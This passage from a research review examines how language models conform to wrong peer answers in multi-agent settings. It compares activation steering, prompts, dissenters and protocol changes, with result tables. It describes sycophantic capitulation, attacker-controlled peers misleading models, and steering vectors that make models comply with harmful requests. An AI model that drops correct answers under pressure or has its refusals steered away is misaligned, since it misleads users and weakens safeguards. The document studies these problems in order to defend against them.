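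According to the conference summary of *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the model often restarts in response to its own off-topic text, although this does not fully explain how it then stays on topic. Steering towards conformity may not trigger such restarts, because a group's plausible answer may not look out of place, as the absurd text produced by steering towards body positions soon does. An experiment that measures only the probability of the next letter also gives the model no chance to correct itself. The researchers could not tell whether the 70B model differed because of its size, its design or its training.

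The second finding comes from an informal blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. Its author tried to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between a model's states at the words "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird. At each steering strength, the author recorded how often the answers mentioned an owl and how well the model did on five short programming problems.

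Smaller models gave the wrong answer at steering strengths that left their programming ability fairly intact, but the larger ones became incoherent before they stated the wrong fact. The trend was the same for two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, but the author tested these on only the three smaller models.

The test is too small to establish a limit on steering. It used a simple vector, and one commenter recommended steering at more layers and using more varied questions. Another commenter, using a different method, reported no clear limit up to 12 billion parameters. The author suspects that larger models store a well-known fact more redundantly, making it harder for one vector to override. If so, a large model might still be easy to steer on questions where its own answer is weak, which are also the questions where groups have the most influence.

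### How a steering vector acts through attention

A steering vector could change how much weight an attention head gives each earlier token, or what information the head carries over.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, separated the two for refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, making them refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. Before each new token, they ran the model without steering and saved its attention weights. They then ran it with steering, using the saved weights so the vector could not change where any head attended. In further tests, they blocked other routes.

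| What the researchers blocked | Average loss of steering effect (%) |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.8 |
| All changes in what heads carry over | 64.0 |
| Only the vector's direct effect on what heads carry over | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.2 |

The refusal vector evidently works mostly by changing what the heads carry, with help from the feed-forward blocks. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If $a_j$ is the weight that a head gives to token $j$, $h_j$ is that token's state and $W$ turns a state into what the head carries over, then adding $\alpha s$ to every state gives

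$$\sum_j a_j W(h_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j a_j W h_j + \alpha W s$$

because the weights add up to one. The extra term $\alpha W s$ is the same wherever the head attends. When Cheng and colleagues translated such terms into words, several heads turned out to favour words such as "forbidding" or "safety", even in a case where the vector itself translated into nothing meaningful.

The same account may not apply to conformity. The calculation depends on adding the vector at every token, as Cheng and colleagues did, but the injections in *Silent Dissent* changed only the last position. Earlier tokens therefore keep their ordinary states, and most of the constant term disappears. Which tokens the last position attends to could then matter much more.

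Conformity also depends on attention in a way that refusal need not, because the peers' answer reaches the final position only if attention heads carry it there. Sun and colleagues found that persuasion succeeds when a particular head shifts its attention to the wrong option. A vector that reduced conformity might therefore have to change where heads attend. Such changes in attention hardly mattered for steering refusal, but Cheng and colleagues warn that some of their findings may be unique to refusal. Freezing the attention weights while subtracting a conformity direction would directly test whether steering conformity depends on changing attention.

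### Tests for a claim to control conformity

Steering can lower the number of conforming answers by damaging the model or making it disagree with everything. Six tests would help rule out such explanations.

A steering vector should have more effect than random vectors of the same length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from one category of story event, and at the two highest strengths a random direction alone lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 points. A single random vector is a weak control because it may be unusually harmless or harmful. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors.

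The effect should also carry over to questions and prompt formats not used to make the vector. In the same 2026 study of answer formats, steering had a large average effect relative to random vectors in the original format and two others. When the researchers reversed the answer labels, the average fell to about zero. Some of those vectors may have represented the label rather than its meaning, which is a particular risk for conformity vectors built from the letters A to D.

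Tests should include correct peers as well as wrong ones, since an intervention that makes a model keep its own answer can also make it reject good corrections, as Hussain and Nielbo found with prompts. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy also cut agreement with correct factual statements by 20 per cent, making the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round. Agreement with false statements was already so low that it could hardly fall, so a test using only false statements would have missed this effect.

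Steering should not change the model's accuracy when no peer answers are shown, because a vector that lowers it is changing more than the response to a group. The model's written answers should also remain fluent. Measuring only the probability of a single answer letter cannot check this, because a model could pass that test and still be unable to finish a sentence.

Finally, researchers should try both signs of $\alpha$, because a conformity direction should have opposite effects, whereas general damage would tend to have the same effect either way. This test works best together with random vectors. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steering at the highest strength raised the rate of the chosen events by about 26 points or lowered it by about 33, depending on the sign, compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, the rise was larger than the fall, at 34 points versus 25.

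The table applies these tests to the published interventions on group influence. A dash marks a test with no known result.

| Intervention | Random vectors | New questions or formats | Correct peers | No peers | Fluency | Both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumarappan and Mujoo, pressure direction and features | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz, colleagues' opinion | – | – | – | Partly: kept 91.2% of correct answers | Failed at higher strength | – |
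| *Silent Dissent*, premise of the right answer | Passed in two of four models | Partly: new facts, but strength chosen afterwards | – | – | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues, bandwagon direction | – | Passed: also changed free-text posts | – | – | – | Partly: index rose with strength |
| Zeng, majority-backed instructions | Failed | – | – | – | Failed | – |

A row of dashes does not mean that an intervention failed, and Kumarappan and Mujoo used their interventions mainly to study how pressure works. The premise injection has the best controls, but the researchers tested it only at positive values of $\alpha$.

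The most serious gap is the empty column for correct peers. In the arithmetic experiment with a single user, steering that made the model resist false claims also made it reject valid corrections, and the same could easily happen with groups. Kumarappan and Mujoo already have a procedure in which all the peers argue for the right answer, so they could subtract their direction there too. They would need questions that the model gets wrong on its own, because they kept only those it answered correctly.

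## Do prompts, dissenters and changed protocols work better than steering?

A good method should help a model resist wrong peers while still letting it learn from correct ones, since a model that ignores all its peers avoids conformity but also misses their corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found this trade-off in training. Models trained only to resist persuasion kept more of their correct answers but largely lost the ability to accept corrections. Models trained only to accept persuasion had the opposite problem. Training on both kinds of case gave the best overall accuracy.

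### The trade-off between resistance and receptivity

In August 2026, Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods against both correct and incorrect groups. All six change only the prompt, so none uses activation steering. For each of the 23 models, they measured resistance, the share of correct solo answers the model kept when the group was wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong solo answers it corrected when the group was right.

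The methods were:

- Devil's Advocate: one of the four peers disagrees with the others and gives a different wrong answer.
- Question Distillation: the prompt tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers.
- Empowered Persona: the system prompt describes the model as a confident, independent expert.
- Reflection: the prompt asks the model to reconsider the question on its own merits.
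- Anchored Reconsideration: the prompt tells the model to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the peers are right.
- Reasoning first: the model works through the question step by step before answering. The other five methods require an immediate answer.

The table shows resistance and receptivity without any method, then the change in percentage points that each method produced.

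| Method | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (resistance / receptivity, %) | 74.9 / 59.6 | 41.1 / 70.0 | 17.8 / 94.3 |
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
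| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

On each question set, the five immediate-answer methods and the condition with no method lie close to a single downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the resistance–receptivity frontier. For MMLU, their averages give approximately

$$\text{resistance} = 104 - 0.48 \times \text{receptivity}$$

Each extra point of resistance therefore comes with a drop of about two points in receptivity. The line was fitted to just six averages, and the researchers tried only one wording of each method. But the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU, and within all 23 on the other two sets.

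This is probably because a wrong peer and a correct one look the same in the prompt. An instruction can make the model lean more towards its own answer, but it can't limit that lean to cases where the peers are wrong. Hussain and Nielbo wrote Anchored Reconsideration to avoid a fixed lean, but on MMLU it still reduced receptivity by more than twice as much as it increased resistance.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the peers. Let $A$ be the model's solo accuracy, $q_w$ the chance that it meets a unanimous wrong group when it is right, and $q_r$ the chance that it meets a unanimous correct group when it is wrong. Then

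$$\text{change in accuracy} = A\,q_w\,\Delta_{\text{resistance}} + (1-A)\,q_r\,\Delta_{\text{receptivity}}$$

The Reflection prompt can be a good defence against hostile peers but a poor choice for ordinary collaboration. With competent peers, $A$ might be 75 per cent, $q_w$ 5 per cent and $q_r$ 40 per cent. Using the MMLU figures, Reflection would then save 0.3 correct answers per hundred questions but lose 1.5 corrections, so accuracy would fall. If an attacker controlled the peers, and $q_w$ were 50 per cent and $q_r$ 10 per cent, Reflection would raise accuracy by about 2.6 points.

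*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found a similar trade-off in four smaller models. The researchers asked the models to reconsider after they had answered in the presence of six peers. Harmful revisions fell from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent when the peers were wrong, but beneficial revisions also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent, when the peers were correct. Reconsidering mostly made the models return to their first answers, which were still visible in the conversation.

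### When reasoning helps with both

Reasoning first was the only method in Hussain and Nielbo's comparison that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on any question set, although neither rise on MMLU was statistically significant. They then divided MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that rely on recall. Reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on the first group, but changed neither by much on the recall subjects.

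The researchers chose this division after seeing the overall pattern, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. A rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so the researchers had at least applied their rule consistently.

The explanation is plausible because a completed calculation gives the model evidence independent of the peers, which can help it distinguish a correct group from a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo expect a search or calculation tool to work even better, but have not tested this.

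However, part of the gain in receptivity may be unrelated to peers. The models answered the solo round without reasoning, and some would probably have corrected their own mistakes if allowed to reason alone. The experiment did not include a solo round with reasoning. The gain is still useful in practice, but it does not show that reasoning makes a model better at judging its peers.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revisions from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but it also reduced beneficial revisions. The models reasoned both before and after seeing the peers' answers, and their first reasoning stayed visible, so a model that had reasoned its way to a wrong answer could follow the same faulty argument again. The questions it still got wrong after reasoning were probably also harder. Reasoning afresh may make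 a model more open to correction than rereading an earlier argument, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

### A peer who gives the right answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend building dissent into the system instead of relying on prompts. They replaced one of three wrong peers with one who argued for the correct answer, and also tried dissenters who argued badly or gave no argument. As before, the percentages measure how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal state was closer to the wrong answer.

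| Where the peers' answers appear | Three wrong peers | One correct, strong argument | One correct, no argument | One correct, weak argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 75.75 | 5.25 | 13.25 | 13.75 |
| Model's own turns | 97.75 | 24.50 | 34.75 | 44.25 |
| Tool output | 97.75 | 44.25 | 55.25 | 67.50 |

A dissenter with a strong argument lowered the conformity rate by more than 50 points in every position, though much more conformity remained in the model's own turns and in tool output than in the user's turn. A dissenter who named the correct answer without arguing for it achieved 80 to 90 per cent of this reduction. Outside the user's turn, a dissenter with a weak argument was less effective than one with no argument.

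The dissenter may not have caused the whole drop. A prompt with a dissenter cannot truthfully include the statement that all three models agree, which greatly increased the group's influence in the same researchers' other tests.

A more basic objection is that the experimenters supplied the right answer. Anyone who already knew which peer was correct would not need to ask the model, so in a real system a correct dissenter is present only if one of the peers happens to be right.

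A designer could appoint a peer to argue against any consensus, but that peer would have to choose an alternative without knowing the correct answer. On a question with four options, a random alternative is correct one third of the time when the group is wrong, and never when the group is right. Disagreement can also weaken the influence of correct peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, models corrected 51.5 per cent of their mistakes when all six peers gave the correct answer, but 32.7 per cent when three did and the other three each gave a different wrong answer.

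A correct dissenter does not always reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues found that one correct peer among seven made no difference on average. A correct peer from the model's own group reduced conformity to a wrong majority from another group, but only from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, a single dissenter raised Qwen2-72B's conformity rate under the Trust protocol from about 30 to 39.9 per cent. That dissenter had given wrong answers in the earlier rounds while the rest of the group was right, so the model had some reason to discount it.

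### A peer who gives another wrong answer

Devil's Advocate doesn't require the right answer. In Zhu and colleagues' original version, one extra participant gives a wrong answer that differs from the majority's. The dissenter doesn't have to be correct if breaking unanimity is enough to stop a model from conforming. Asch's students made fewer errors even when the dissenter was more wrong than the majority.

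The method clearly reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, the two models that conformed most, and had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2. It also reduced conformity on opinion questions. In a separate sycophancy test, a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. Adding a second wrong answer to the prompt raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of correct answers from 74.8 to 87.6 per cent.

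Hussain and Nielbo could not reproduce a reliable benefit from Devil's Advocate. On MMLU, it lowered resistance in 14 of their 23 models, and its average gain of 1.5 points was compatible with no effect. By contrast, replacing one wrong peer with a correct dissenter lowered conformity by 7.5 points. They conclude that a dissenter helps because of the content of its answer, not because it breaks unanimity.

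Zhu and colleagues added a participant and left the majority intact, while Hussain and Nielbo replaced one of the four majority peers. Replacing a peer also removes a vote for the wrong answer, which should have made Hussain and Nielbo's version more effective, so the difference in design does not explain their weaker result. The choice of models might explain it, since Zhu and colleagues tested only four small models and the effect varied even among those.

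### Summaries instead of repeated answers

Question Distillation, also from Zhu and colleagues, replaces the list of individual answers with a one-sentence summary that all previous participants chose B. They developed it after looking at which parts of the prompt Llama-3-8B attended to when it answered. In their example, the model attended heavily to each repeated B and conformed. With the summary, it attended less to the group's choice and answered correctly.

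Conformity fell substantially across their tests. Their attention example does not prove why it fell, since a model can attend to a word without that word changing its answer. But one of Kumarappan and Mujoo's controls supports the general idea. The conformity rate was 30.25 per cent when the prompt stated, without giving arguments, that three models agreed on a wrong answer, and 75.75 per cent when three named peers argued for that answer.

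The method in Hussain and Nielbo's table has the same name but works differently. It leaves the peers' separate answers in the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore how they were framed. Its loss of receptivity therefore does not show how much an actual summary would reduce receptivity. An actual summary would also remove any reasons the peers gave, some of which may be good.

### Personas, reflection and other instructions

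Weng and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction on BenchForm. One, the empowered persona, replaced the usual system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", with prompts that encourage independent thinking. The independence rate, the share of correct answers that stayed correct under both the Trust and Doubt protocols, rose from 28.6 to 40.0 per cent in Llama-3-70B and from 57.6 to 68.6 per cent in Qwen2-72B.

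Reflection meant asking the model to double-check an answer it had already given. The independence rate of Llama-3-70B rose to 68.5 per cent, and its conformity rate under Trust fell from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent. But the conformity rate of Qwen2-72B under Trust rose from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent, because the model tended to abandon its original answer and join the majority.

Weng and colleagues' scoring also obscures a drawback of the persona. When the peers were right, the researchers measured the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected, which is the same as receptivity. Their charts treat a lower share as an improvement, although they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that learning from correct peers can be beneficial. The persona lowered this share in both models, as expected from the frontier.

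System prompts also work best against the form of pressure they describe. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested five system prompts. The most effective one told the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said, and to verify them by its own reasoning. When named peers argued for the wrong answer, this prompt lowered the rate from 75.75 to 10.75 per cent, while the least effective lowered it to 56.5 per cent.

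The same sceptical prompt helped much less when the pressure changed. It lowered the rate by 28 points when an assertion of the wrong answer followed the unnamed arguments, and by 14 points when that assertion appeared without any peers. Kumarappan and Mujoo also report almost no effect without the forced answer prefix. This may come from the calibration problem that made very different prompts score alike, so it is weak evidence against the sceptical prompt. They tested none of the prompts against correct peers.

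A prompt could be more selective if the system used it only when needed. Hao and colleagues trained a model to predict which answers were most at risk of harmful conformity, and gave a cautionary instruction in the riskiest cases first. This targeting can avoid the trade-off only if the predictions distinguish cases where the peers are wrong from cases where they are right.

### Changing who sees what, and when

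A system can also limit conformity by having every model answer before it sees the others' answers. In the debates in *When Order Matters* (2026), the models instead answer in sequence. The first model answers alone, the second sees that answer, and the third sees both earlier answers. A mistake by the first model can therefore influence all the later models.

As calculated earlier, a majority of three independent models is right 78.4 per cent of the time if each is right 70 per cent of the time. If the second and third speakers each copy the first half the time, and otherwise answer independently, this falls to 72.1 per cent. Real models copy more selectively, so the example shows only how copying can waste independent evidence.

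Collecting private answers first adds little work, because each model has to answer anyway. If discussion makes the answers worse, the system can fall back on a vote among the private ones. Debate added little to that vote in Batra and colleagues' experiments. But collecting private answers does not remove errors that copies of one model share.

Designers also choose whether a model sees its earlier answer when it reads the other models' answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then read advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. On average, the model changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when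 the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1 per cent when they showed it.

Showing the model its first answer prevented all changes when the advice agreed or was blank. This protected wrong answers as well as right ones. Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. A model can therefore be both too attached to its own answer and too easily moved by criticism. In *Silent Dissent*, hiding the answer made Llama conform less but made the other three models conform more.

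*When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) proposes anonymising the responses so that a model cannot tell its own earlier answer from its peers'. The aim is to stop the model from deferring too much to its peers or favouring its own answer too much. Anonymising would also remove meaningless group labels, which had a large effect in Soffer and colleagues' experiments. But hiding identities may also hide a peer's track record, which is useful evidence.

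### How steering compares

Prompts and protocols are easier to apply than steering because they work with closed models and need no separate setup for each model. Once set up, however, steering adds almost no computation, whereas step-by-step reasoning makes every answer longer.

Direct comparisons with steering are rare, and none involve groups. Genadi and colleagues tested how models responded when a user questioned a correct answer, comparing a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful with steering applied to selected attention heads. Steering the heads worked better, and the rate at which the two models gave up correct answers fell to 34.4 and 25.0 per cent. Steering the feed-forward blocks was sometimes worse than not intervening. Well-placed steering can therefore work better than one general instruction, but a prompt written for this kind of challenge might have done better.

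Outside conformity, *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that the best steering methods outperformed prompts in some models but not consistently.

Steering may face the same trade-off as prompts, because a vector calculated in advance does not account for whether a particular group is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* shows how unpredictably steering can reduce agreement with correct facts. The same vector at the same strength reduced it by 3.4 points when the prompt was casual and by 30 points when it was neutral.

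Results with single users are more encouraging. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the failure named in its title, but also describes an experiment with vectors for doubtful and scrutinising characters. These vectors reduced sycophancy by 68 to 98 per cent as much as a purpose-built vector did, and accuracy held up when the user was right. A similar test with correct and wrong groups would show whether steering can rise above the frontier.

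Anyone who can change a model's weights can also train it to resist conformity, but training is expensive and its results are mixed. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), most of the models trained by reinforcement learning still lost accuracy when peers were present, in one case by almost 19 points.

| Method | Access and cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona or sceptical prompt | Prompt only; almost free | Many models, with wrong and correct peers | Rejects correct peers too; weaker against unfamiliar pressure |
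| Reflection | Prompt only; sometimes a second answer | Many models, with wrong and correct peers | Costs corrections; can push a model towards the group |
| Reasoning first | Prompt only; longer answers | Many models, with wrong and correct peers | Little benefit when the model cannot work out the answer |
| Summary of peers' answers | Control over the prompt; cheap | Four small models, wrong peers only | Discards peers' reasons |
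| Wrong dissenter | Control over the prompt; cheap | Conflicting | May have no effect |
| Correct dissenter | A peer who happens to be right | Large effect in one model, small or none on average elsewhere | Needs the right answer |
| Private answers first | Control over the order; cheap | Debate adds little to an initial vote | Shared errors remain |
| Anonymous responses | Control over the prompt; cheap | Indirect | May hide useful track records |
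| Balanced training | Model weights; expensive | A few models | One-sided training removes a useful ability |
| Activation steering | Internal states; setup for each model | A few models, mostly wrong peers | Weakens the wrong answer more than it restores the right one |

These methods cannot yet be ranked with confidence because the results depend more on the experiment than on the method. A single correct dissenter lowered the conformity rate by 70.5 points in Kumarappan and Mujoo's test and by 7.5 points in Hussain and Nielbo's, and made no difference on average in Soffer and colleagues'. Within Hussain and Nielbo's study, the gap in resistance between the best and worst methods on MMLU was only 6.4 points. A fair ranking would require testing prompts, protocols and steering on the same models and questions, with groups that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.
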